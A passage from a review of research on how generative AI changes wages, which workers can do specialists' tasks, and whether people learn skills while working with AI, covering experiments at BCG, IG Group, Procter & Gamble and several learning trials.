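Two occupations could fit the theory by chance, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303. They scored how expert each task was by its description, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of expertise. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. Occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones tended to have falling relative wages and rising employment, while those that gained expert tasks or lost inexpert ones tended to have the reverse.

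The theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that expertise runs along a single scale, so anyone who can do a harder task can also do every easier one. It also assumes that each worker must be able to do every task in the job that a machine has not taken over, and that once a machine does a task, the expertise for it is no longer needed.

The first assumption does not fit a marketer and an analyst well, since neither could simply do the other's job. The last assumption is a bigger problem for cross-role work. A company that automates price calculations with reliable software may no longer need anyone who can do them by hand. But AI may let the marketer do the analyst's task while it still sometimes chooses misleading comparisons, and someone needs an analyst's expertise to notice them.

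Some evidence on the theory comes from the period since ChatGPT's release. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) summarizes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who used hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. They found that only automation that lowers a job's required expertise predicted stagnant wages and job losses. The wage result supports Autor and Thompson's theory, but the job losses contradict its prediction that more people will enter such jobs. Employers may have cut hiring faster than newcomers could arrive. The sample of 39 countries also limits how much the study could detect.

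### Lower entry barriers and wages

Hosseini and Lichtinger try to predict what AI will do to wages by weighing two opposing effects. AI makes workers in an occupation more productive, which raises their wages, but it also lets more people qualify for the occupation, which lowers wages. They had language models rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without an AI assistant, and put the ratings into a model of the labour market.

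In this model, AI mostly benefits workers in the occupations that require the most expertise. They become much more productive and face little new competition, because few people are close to qualifying even with AI's help. Workers in upper-middle occupations also become more productive but lose much of the extra pay that came from scarce skills. Workers in low-wage occupations gain a little because some of their colleagues move up, leaving fewer people competing for those jobs. Overall, wage inequality between occupations rises because the productivity gains outweigh the effect of lower barriers to entry.

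A second version of the model accounts for knowledge distance, so a nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer. In this version, easier retraining alone reduces long-run wage inequality between occupations by about 9%, and about 80% of that reduction occurs within nine years.

These results are projections from a model that keeps the list of tasks and occupations fixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that the ratings of how much AI simplifies a task are hard to validate. The model also treats people as qualified once they meet the lower requirement, so it is of little use for understanding outsiders who can produce a convincing analysis but cannot tell whether it is right.

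In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) suggest another reason outsiders may not benefit. In their model, AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If a specialist produces work worth 80 and an outsider work worth 40, an AI that adds 40 to each reduces the specialist's lead from 100% to 50%. Employers then find it harder to judge skill from someone's work, so they rely more on formal credentials. The marketer could do an analyst's tasks and still not get an analyst's job, though Chen and Meng stress that nobody has tested this prediction. They also expect some of the value of human skill to pass to companies that own data and computing infrastructure.

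Older data give a reason to doubt that taking on other people's tasks raises pay. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, measured how much the tasks of 302 US occupations overlapped in 1977 and 2018. Wages grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks became less distinctive and in those that added tasks many other occupations already did. They grew faster in occupations that added distinctive tasks.

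If AI continues this pattern, analysts will become somewhat less distinctive when marketers start analysing data, and marketers will gain a task that many other people can also do, so neither would have much of a case for a raise. But the pattern is only an association, and employers may have added common tasks to jobs that were already losing value for other reasons.

### Whether jobs split or widen

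Most of these wage estimates compare existing occupations, but employers can also change which tasks belong to each job. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who also gives an expert easier tasks pays expert wages for that easier work. If someone else does the easier tasks, that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Employers divide tasks between jobs at the point where the extra wages balance this extra work.

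Automation can widen a worker's job if operating the machine takes knowledge the worker already has, whereas it splits the job if anyone can operate the machine in a standard way. The marketer knows who received the discount email and why, and an AI agent needs that information to choose a fair comparison. This is a reason to give the analysis to the marketer, as long as the marketer knows the information is relevant and tells the agent.

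In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for general readers, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who used to classify images and advise other doctors. If AI reads the images, the hospital could combine advising doctors and monitoring the AI in one job, or give the monitoring to a separate specialist. The combined job rewards people who are fairly good at both tasks, while separate jobs reward people who are excellent at one.

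Gans shows theoretically that even a careful study can get the direction of AI's effect on wages wrong if it assumes that jobs keep the same tasks. Demirer and colleagues also leave open whether jobs will become broader. AI reduces the skill needed to do several tasks, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also make handovers easier, which favours narrow jobs.

Some early data come from Upwork, where Chin and colleagues counted how often job posts combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Such pairs made up 8.4% of task pairs in posts that involved AI and 2.4% in other posts. The AI posts were only slightly broader, averaging 3.35 tasks compared with 3.19.

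Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same kind of work and month, but hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour also worked about 41% more hours on AI-related contracts in the first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore probably reflect bigger projects more than scarcer skills.

Many of the unusual pairs combined an AI-related task with a traditional one, such as chatbot development with application integration, and fewer combined two traditional tasks. The posts also don't include the freelancers' professions, so a client who asked for both AI-generated video and video editing may have hired a video editor who learned to use AI, or someone who had never edited a video.

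## How well people perform outside their field with AI

The Upwork data show what clients ask for, but not how good the work is when someone from another profession does it. Researchers can measure this in experiments by giving people an unfamiliar task, randomly choosing who may use AI, and having specialists or managers grade the results. They have run three such experiments inside large companies: Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the trading company IG Group, and Procter & Gamble. AI brought outsiders close to specialists' performance on some tasks, but helped them much less or not at all on others.

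### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked management consultants at BCG to do data science tasks in the spring of 2024. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, after 15–20 minutes of training in prompting it for technical problems. The other half could not use AI and were trained to use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

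There were three tasks. Each consultant attempted two of them, with 90 minutes for each, and 487 consultants submitted work for both.

- **Coding:** Write code to clean and combine two files of sales data and find the top five customers. The researchers divided the work into ten steps and gave marks for each correct one.
- **Statistics:** Correct a faulty AI-written plan for predicting which couples will take out a mortgage, interpret some plots and work out probabilities. The researchers told participants not to paste the questions into ChatGPT.
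- **Prediction:** Use past football results to estimate how predictable each match was. Many methods are defensible here, so the researchers scored each answer by how close it came to the data scientists' answers.

The table sets the data scientists' average at 100. The last column covers consultants who said beforehand that they were comfortable with coding.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | With AI, already able to code |
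|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 37 | 86 | 95 |
| Statistics | 68 | 88 | 95 |
| Prediction | 57 | 74 | 80 |

*GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), BCG's own report on the experiment, reports that even consultants who had never written code scored 84 on the coding task with AI, compared with 29 without it. Many of those without AI did little more than open the files and clean the first few messy entries.

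Consultants with AI scored 14 points lower than data scientists on the coding task. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the two groups did equally well, because the difference was not statistically significant. But the margin of error is wide, partly because only about 30 data scientists did this task. The consultants could have been anywhere from about 30 points behind the data scientists to 2 points ahead. In statistics and prediction, the consultants with AI did significantly worse than the data scientists.

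The coding scores also give credit for partly finished work. The researchers had planned to mark the final list of customers as right or wrong, but they changed the measure because almost nobody got it right. Of the 167 consultants who submitted code written with AI, five had the correct list. None of the 133 who submitted code without AI did. Time pressure probably explains much of this. Still, someone who does nine steps correctly but forgets to remove duplicates can score well with a wrong final list, like the marketer whose analysis shows 61,000 customers at a shop that has 40,000.

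The scoring of the prediction task may exaggerate the gap, because it uses the data scientists' own answers as the standard. An answer loses marks for being unlike any of theirs, even if it uses a sensible method that none of them chose.

However, comparing the consultants with data scientists who had no AI favors the consultants. A company choosing between a marketer and an analyst would normally let both use AI, and the last column of the table suggests that people with relevant skills do better with it. An analyst with AI might have scored well above 100. Wiles and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment shows that AI can bring outsiders near the level of specialists working without it, but not that the gap between the two groups has closed.

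### How much prior knowledge helped

The consultants also had some knowledge related to the coding task, though they were outsiders to it. Sack and colleagues point out that most consultants know the basics of data cleaning from using no-code tools, so they knew roughly what a correct result should look like. Someone from a less related field would have had less knowledge to draw on, even with the same AI.

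Prior coding experience affected scores differently on each task. In statistics, consultants who could code scored 24 points higher than those who had never coded without AI, but only about 8 points higher with it. In coding, their lead fell slightly with AI, from 15 points to 11. In prediction, experienced coders had no advantage without AI but led by about 14 points with it. AI raised experienced coders' prediction scores by about 27 points, compared with only 9 for people who had never coded.

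GPT-4 was weakest on the prediction task. It was likely to misinterpret the goal if someone pasted in the whole task, so users had to break the problem into parts and notice when an answer was going wrong. This may be why experience helped more on that task. However, the difference between gains of 27 and 9 points could be due to chance, because each group was small.

Sack and colleagues also report that participants with AI were more likely than those without it to be misled on the prediction task, but also 15 percentage points more likely to choose a machine-learning method and apply it properly. Their average score was higher, so either AI helped more people than it misled, or the gains were larger than the losses. For a company, though, an analyst with consistently average results may be more useful than a marketer whose results are sometimes excellent and sometimes badly wrong.

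Sack and colleagues suggest that a generalist marketer could take on a marketing analyst's tasks with AI. The experiment provides some evidence for this in data cleaning. It provides less evidence about the discount email, because none of the tasks asked the consultants to choose a fair comparison for a question from their own work. Wiles and colleagues also note that they did not test a whole data science project. Most of the researchers worked for BCG, which advises companies on using AI, and one worked for OpenAI.

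### What the consultants knew afterwards

After the tasks, all the consultants answered five questions on coding, statistics and machine learning without ChatGPT. Those who had used AI for the tasks did no better than the others. The differences showed no consistent pattern, ranging from 7.5 percentage points in favour of those who had worked without AI to 5 points in favour of those who had used it. A consultant who had scored 86 on a coding task with AI therefore knew about as much as one who had scored 37 without it.

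Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes a person stronger only while they have it on. This matters to anyone who hires or promotes people based on work done with AI.

The test is much weaker evidence that AI prevented learning. Consultants who had spent ninety minutes on the Python task did no better on the coding question than those who had not, whether or not they had used AI, so even working without AI taught them nothing that the test could detect. The test also had only five questions, and about 91% of the group without AI knew the chance of getting three heads in a row, which left almost no room for improvement on that question. Participants did not know they would be tested, so they had little reason to study the AI's code.

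Using ChatGPT for an hour or two made the consultants slightly more overconfident in it. After the tasks, they estimated the chance that GPT-4 could answer various questions correctly, such as finding the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. On the four questions that GPT-4 almost always got wrong, consultants who had worked without AI put its chance of success at 65–75% on average, and those who had just used it gave estimates 5–10 points higher.

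The consultants had used GPT-4 on tasks that suited it fairly well, so they understandably came away impressed. They may also have missed some of its mistakes. A marketer who does a few easy analyses with AI could become overconfident in the same way and then not ask an analyst for help with a harder one.

### Articles at IG Group

The BCG participants all came from the same profession. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) instead compared people whose jobs were closer to or further from the task. In its experiment, people at IG Group, a British company that runs an online trading platform, had to produce an article for the company's website.

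The insiders were writers who regularly produced such articles. The adjacent outsiders were marketing specialists in the same department who did not write articles, and the distant outsiders were software developers and data scientists. Each person planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some people in each group an AI tool built for IG.

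*Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports average scores for the 78 employees who took part, whose work IG executives rated from 1 to 5.

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

AI eliminated the writers' lead in planning, and both groups of outsiders with AI did better than writers without it. In writing, the marketing specialists came within 0.04 points of the writers, but the technologists scored about half a point less. AI did not raise the technologists' average, which was 3.42 without it. Vendraminelli and colleagues call this limit the "GenAI wall".

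Without AI, the writers also wrote the best articles of any group, but Harvard Business Review doesn't report unaided writing scores for them or the marketing specialists, so it is hard to know how much AI improved the marketing specialists' articles. The marketing specialists work with writers every day and may already have been able to write a decent article.

### Why distance might matter

The researchers argue that AI helps people to the extent that they can judge and improve its output. A plan follows a template, and even a novice can see whether a list of headings makes sense. Writing, however, involves many small choices about tone, emphasis and what will appeal to readers, and these depend on tacit knowledge.

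In interviews after the experiment, the technologists described treating the article like technical documentation. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the technologists cut phrases that sounded like marketing, shortened articles below the best length for search engines, and removed the lines that invite readers to sign up or find out more. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. The marketing specialists knew what such articles were for, so their edits were more likely to help.

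The planning scores don't fit this account quite as well. Without AI, the marketing specialists planned no better than the technologists (3.04 and 3.02), although their own work was much closer to the writers' and should have given them an advantage if closeness helps. Perhaps planning an article depends on techniques that only the writers had learned, whereas judging the finished text depends on knowledge that everyone in marketing shares. Knowledge distance would then vary by task, and a company could not work it out from an organisation chart.

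The experiment also had only one occupation at each distance. Technologists differ from marketing specialists in other ways, including how much they like writing adverts. A test with lawyers, accountants and salespeople would show whether distance itself matters or whether technologists simply prefer short, plain articles more than other people do.

The groups were also small, averaging about 13 people each, because the 78 participants were divided among three occupations, with and without AI. If scores typically differed from their group's average by 0.8 points (an invented figure), the difference between two groups of 13 would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. The near tie between writers and marketing specialists could then hide a real difference of half a point, and some of the technologists' shortfall could be due to chance. Each person also wrote only one article,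 so a good or bad day counted for a lot.

Finally, the ratings measure whether executives liked an article, not whether customers read it. The executives presumably share the marketing department's ideas about what works. If readers, like the technologists, prefer articles without the "marketing spin", some of the edits that lowered the technologists' scores may have been improvements. IG could have tested this by publishing the articles and counting how many readers stayed.

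### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three experiments. It analysed 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. (The 2025 working paper of the same name covered 776.) About half of the participants worked in research and development and the rest in commercial roles such as marketing.

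In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, participants proposed a solution to a real problem facing their part of the business, such as a need for a new product or better packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one technical and one commercial person, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. People in the AI groups had an hour's training with the tool. Experts rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether AI was used. Each proposal received more than three ratings on average.

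Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people from different departments without it.

The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Without AI, people in research and development tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and both groups produced a mixture. Proposals from pairs without AI also clustered towards the technical or commercial end, perhaps because one person dominated, while those from pairs with AI were more evenly spread.

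Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as evidence that AI helps people reason across the boundaries between professions. A simpler explanation is that both groups were submitting the AI's ideas. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences almost word for word in their final proposals. If a chemist and a marketer ask the same model about the same kind of problem and paste in most of its answer, their proposals will resemble each other even if neither has thought about the other's field. The researchers reply that people may question and refine an AI's answers at length before copying them. Participants probably did both, sometimes refining the answers first and sometimes just pasting them in, but the ratings don't measure how often they did each.

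Either explanation could be good for the company, which mainly wants better proposals, but the difference matters after the workshop. A marketer who understands why a new nappy material should work can defend the idea to engineers and adapt it when a test fails, while one who copied the AI's reasoning may not be able to.

### Whether AI closed an expertise gap

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also compared people who regularly develop new products with people in the same business units who do so less often. With AI, the less experienced people working alone did about as well as pairs that had an experienced member but no AI. The researchers conclude that AI can substitute for an experienced colleague's guidance.

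But the experienced and less experienced groups had almost identical average scores when people worked alone without AI (0.010 and −0.009 standard deviations). AI raised the experienced group's average by 0.43 standard deviations and the less experienced group's by 0.32, so it did not help the less experienced group catch up. Developing an early idea for a familiar business may need less specialized experience than the company's job descriptions suggest.

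About 6% of people working alone without AI produced a proposal that ranked in the top tenth. Among individuals with AI, the share was only about 2 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but among pairs with AI it was about 15%. Having both professions work together still seems worthwhile if a company needs one excellent idea more than many good ones.

AI was also less useful for choosing among ideas than for producing them. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because all five were better to begin with.

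Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may have praised people's ideas too readily, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. In cross-role work, this would matter most when the AI offers several options that look equally good to an outsider. The marketer might receive five ways of comparing customers, three of them misleading, and have no good reason to choose one of the two sound ones.

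At Procter & Gamble, people who used AI produced better proposals than those who didn't, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. At BCG, using AI made people overestimate the AI. The two results are compatible, since a person can think highly of AI and still expect their own work with it to be ordinary.

The experts judged how feasible these proposals were, but nobody at the workshop had to make the product. By IG's division of the work, this was closer to planning an article than to writing one, so one would expect AI to help outsiders most with this kind of task.

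### When AI can do the whole task

These experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and at BCG the researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 could not do alone. Current agents could very probably clean and combine two sales files from start to finish. If so, consultants and data scientists could both hand in the agent's answer and get nearly the same score, even though the consultants would know no more data science than before.

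A small calculation helps in thinking about this. Let *m* be the score of the AI's work if nobody changes it, and let *d_s* and *d_o* be the points that the specialist's and the outsider's changes add or take away. The gap between the finished results is:

*(m + d_s) − (m + d_o) = d_s − d_o*

If both people use the same AI in the same way, the AI's quality cancels out when their results are compared. The difference between their results depends on how each person changes the AI's work, so there is no difference if neither changes it, even if the AI is bad.

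None of the three experiments reports a score for AI working alone, so it is hard to know what the "wall" at IG consists of. The table shows two possibilities, assuming every group started from equally good AI drafts.

| If the unedited AI article would score | Effect of technologists' changes | Effect of marketing specialists' changes | Effect of writers' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | −0.02 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
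| 3.9 | −0.52 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

In the first case, the AI's drafts were mediocre, and people with marketing knowledge improved them but the technologists did not, so IG should give the articles to marketing staff. In the second, the drafts were already good and the technologists made them worse, so IG could let the technologists publish the AI's drafts without editing them.

The researchers' own accounts include evidence for both cases. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that people working in an area they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". This fits the first case, as does Harvard Business Review's report that many technologists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. The harmful edits that Candelon and Bojinov describe fit the second. Some technologists may have copied the AI's suggestions while others made them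 worse. Including a group whose AI output was left unedited would have been an easy way to find out how much each behavior contributed.

As AI models improve, specialists can add less to what the models produce. If an AI's article would score 4.8 out of 5, a skilled writer can raise the score by at most 0.2, but a careless editor can still make the article much worse. An outsider who accepts the AI's work unchanged would then nearly match the specialist. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to shift as AI gets better.

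The calculation assumes that everyone gives the AI the same information, but what people tell it may become the more important difference between them. An analyst would tell the AI who got the discount email, which the marketer may not think to mention. A better model can make up for this omission only if it asks or can find the mailing list itself. Agents with access to a company's files will probably make up for such omissions more often than a chatbot in 2024 could, but some of the information they need isn't written down.

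An average score also doesn't show how often people make serious errors, and the earlier rule for keeping or handing over a task depends on that frequency. Suppose 100 outsiders average 95 out of 100 on a task. They might all have scored 95 after a trivial slip, or 95 of them might have produced perfect work and the other five worthless work. The second case is much worse for a company if the worthless work looks as polished as the rest. As AI's typical output improves, such rare failures may account for more of the remaining gap between outsiders and specialists, and experiments with a few dozen people in each group are too small to measure them.

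Some tasks will still be just beyond the newest models, as the BCG tasks were for GPT-4. On those tasks, AI may both help and mislead outsiders, as it did the consultants working with the football data, and people with relevant experience may again gain more from it. If this pattern is real, it will last much longer than findings about the particular tasks on which outsiders fall short.

### Evidence from newer models

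Software would be a good field for a new experiment, because researchers can test whether a program works, and people who have never written code can now ask an agent to build one. The early experiment in which non-programmers built a web page with GPT-3 did not test whether they could build something a business could rely on. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) discusses how the economics of software change when customers make their own.

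Much of the recent research on coding agents concerns professional software developers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), for example, studies Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. Such research can show what agents do for a software company, but not whether someone from another profession could use the same agent to do a programmer's job there.

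Charter suggests asking software engineers, product managers and marketers each to build a new product feature with AI. The experiment would be more informative if it also tested the agent working alone and had people maintain the feature for several months. A 90-minute experiment would count a marketer's working booking page as a success, even if the page leaked customers' addresses or later broke when the company changed its payment system.

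Most experiments lack long, messy tasks. More than 70% of those that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, and most used models from OpenAI. The reviewers call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other work, and how much context it requires. On simple tasks, novices tended to gain more from AI than experienced people did, though some of this may be "passive pasting", the reviewers' term for submitting the AI's answer unchanged. On complex tasks, the results were mixed. Much of the work that passes between professions is complex, so experiments on simple tasks probably make outsiders look more capable than they would be in an ordinary job.

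Some newer studies look at unfamiliar fields but don't compare people's performance with that of specialists. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical field with a language model or with traditional resources, which mainly tests learning. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) asked researchers who work across disciplines about their main field and a secondary one. Four in five were highly confident in their main field, compared with only 4 in 15 in their secondary field.

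These researchers found AI most helpful where they knew least. One participant learned little from it about operations management, her main field, but felt she was learning about labour economics. Another used it to find unfamiliar concepts in language technology and then looked them up. This fits the large gains at BCG among people who had never coded. But the researchers judged the AI's help themselves, and the first participant knew much less about labour economics, so she was less able to notice wrong answers there.

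## Whether people learn a field by working in it with AI

The BCG consultants who used ChatGPT learned no measurable data science from their tasks, but neither did those who worked without it, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether AI hinders learning. Other researchers have tested this more directly by measuring how well people perform without AI after working or practising with it. People who had used AI learned less than those who hadn't in some of these studies, and more in others.

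### How practice produces skill

Suppose the marketer had to find out, without AI or an analyst, whether the discount email kept customers from leaving. The marketer might begin by joining the list of recipients to the list of purchases, and get a total of 61,000 customers at a shop that has 40,000. To find out why, the marketer would have to look through the tables, and might discover that people with two email addresses appear twice. The marketer might also notice that the shop counts customers as active for a year after their last order, which has little to do with the double counting but will matter for the next analysis.

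An AI agent takes over much of this, though it can also supply things that someone working alone would lack.

| Part of practice | What the marketer gains from it | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting | Has to choose a method and recall what they know | The agent chooses, unless the marketer tries first |
| Failing | Finds out which assumption was wrong | The agent may fix the error before the marketer sees it |
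| Getting feedback | Learns what to do differently | The agent can comment on the marketer's own attempt, if there is one |
| Picking up side knowledge | Gets to know the data and its oddities | The agent reads the tables, so the marketer doesn't have to |

Practice without AI also leaves gaps. Nothing in the data shows that the comparison is skewed, so unless an analyst points it out, the marketer could practise for years and learn to clean data but not to compare customers fairly.

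Difficulty helps people learn only up to a point. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites research showing that more effortful practice can help people remember a skill and apply it to new problems, even if they perform worse at first. But someone who spends an afternoon tracking down a misspelt column name learns little about data analysis. Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the choice between giving help and withholding it.

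### When AI does the part that teaches

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps printing while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. It asked about concepts, what pieces of code do and what is wrong with them.

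The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

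Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer in the group without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a function to finish. A programmer can't fix that without learning how Trio handles waiting, and the quiz tested such concepts. The gap in quiz scores was largest on the questions about finding faults in code, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

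Some of the time that AI saves is probably time people would have spent on side problems that teach them little of use. In a trial run with 20 people, those with AI were significantly faster, and those without it lost much of their time to ordinary Python syntax. The researchers therefore added syntax hints for the main experiment.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

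| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
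| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. The programmers chose their own way of working, and the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions, so these scores don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations. The 86% also comes from only two people. To find out whether asking questions causes learning, researchers would have to assign people to do it at random.

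The trial was also short, and the programmers took the quiz within minutes of finishing. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had asked them to work as fast as they could and paid them the same fee whatever they learned. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because chat users at least have to think about what to ask. That seems likely to matter most for outsiders, who start with less knowledge than these professional programmers and so have fewer good questions to ask.

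The mathematics experiment mentioned at the start of the report is much larger. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost, it ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions. Students practised problems on material already covered in class, using their notes and textbook, and then took an exam without help. During practice, some classes could also use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, while others had a version instructed to give hints but not the answer.

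The ordinary chatbot's 48% gain in practice and 17% loss in the exam, mentioned earlier, are relative to the scores of students without AI. The 17 in the programming trial is a difference in percentage points, equivalent to a relative drop of about a quarter. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems correctly than students who practised alone, but did no better in the exam, according to The Hechinger Report. The hints helped them solve the practice problems, but apparently taught them no more than ordinary practice would have. Students who used AI, including the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

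The harm from the ordinary chatbot probably carries over to adults better than the tutor's protection does. The programming trial found a similar loss among working adults, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites studies in various fields in which people did worse unaided after practising with unrestricted AI. But a school can decide which chatbot its students use, and the students are there to learn, whereas a marketer with a deadline who wants a chart and gets a hint will open a different chatbot.

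Adults who do want to learn may still benefit from such designs. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that, in a study with bar exam material, immediate gains were 0.56 standard deviations larger with a system built for learning than with a plain assistant, though the uncertainty range was 0.10 to 1.05. The comparison with an AI that simply acted as a teacher was too uncertain to show which was better.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking an AI for help. People asked more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. More independent effort was linked to larger gains in skill even in a statistical model that estimated people's initial ability separately, in case weaker solvers had asked more. Scores earned with AI also overstated how well people would do alone.

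### When people learn from the AI's answers

Researchers have also found people who kept their gains after losing access to AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers for a large software company, some of whom got an AI tool built on GPT-3. The tool suggested replies during customer chats, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Those with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

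Software outages, lasting from a few minutes to a few hours, let the researchers test whether newcomers had learned faster with the tool or only followed its suggestions. During outages, workers' chats took 15–25% less time than before they had the tool. If they had only been following suggestions, they should have returned to their old pace or a slower one. The gain was small in an outage one month after the tool arrived and larger in one after three months.

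Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning were faster during outages. Those who mostly ignored the suggestions did not speed up, although they too had gained months of experience, so experience alone is less likely to explain the result. But keen workers may follow more suggestions and also learn more from the rest of their work.

Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. They also suggest that workers did better during outages than with the tool working, when it shortened chats by only 10–15%. That seems unlikely, so customers may have brought easier problems during the outages, or the true gain may be smaller. The researchers also knew only how long these chats took, not whether the customer's problem was solved. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI changed how workers dealt with customers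 even beyond the stage where it helped them directly, but did not improve how often they resolved the problem.

Still, the support workers could have learned in several ways. They adopted only 38% of the suggestions on average, so they were constantly deciding which to use, and they saw at once how the customer reacted. Even on normal days the tool offered nothing in 30–40% of chats, which gave them regular practice on their own. The suggested replies also showed them how to be quicker, which managers often hadn't explained in the short weekly coaching sessions they held before the tool arrived.

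Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that AI can teach writing by example in the same way. In one experiment, 2,238 people read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised by rewriting a clumsy cover letter alone, others practised with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles, and the rest did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

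People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. Their lead was just as large the next day. By then, people who had practised alone did no detectably better than people who hadn't practised at all. In another experiment, people who practised with AI improved slightly more than people who got personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. In a third, people who only read a letter that AI had rewritten learned as much as those who used the tool.

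The scoring somewhat inflates these results. GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people who had seen the tool's output had seen what would earn marks. Human readers who chose between pairs of letters noticed a smaller difference. Letters from the AI group won 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone, and the readers had no preference between the AI group and the group with human editors. The people who practised alone were also a weak comparison, because they had only about four minutes and one suggested improvement. The AI group's tie with the editor group is more impressive.

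### Why AI helps some people learn

People who put in less effort do not always learn less, as the cover letters show. Spending more time does not guarantee learning either. The programmers who kept asking AI to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand took about as long as people without AI but did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. Effort seems to help when people put it into what they need to learn.

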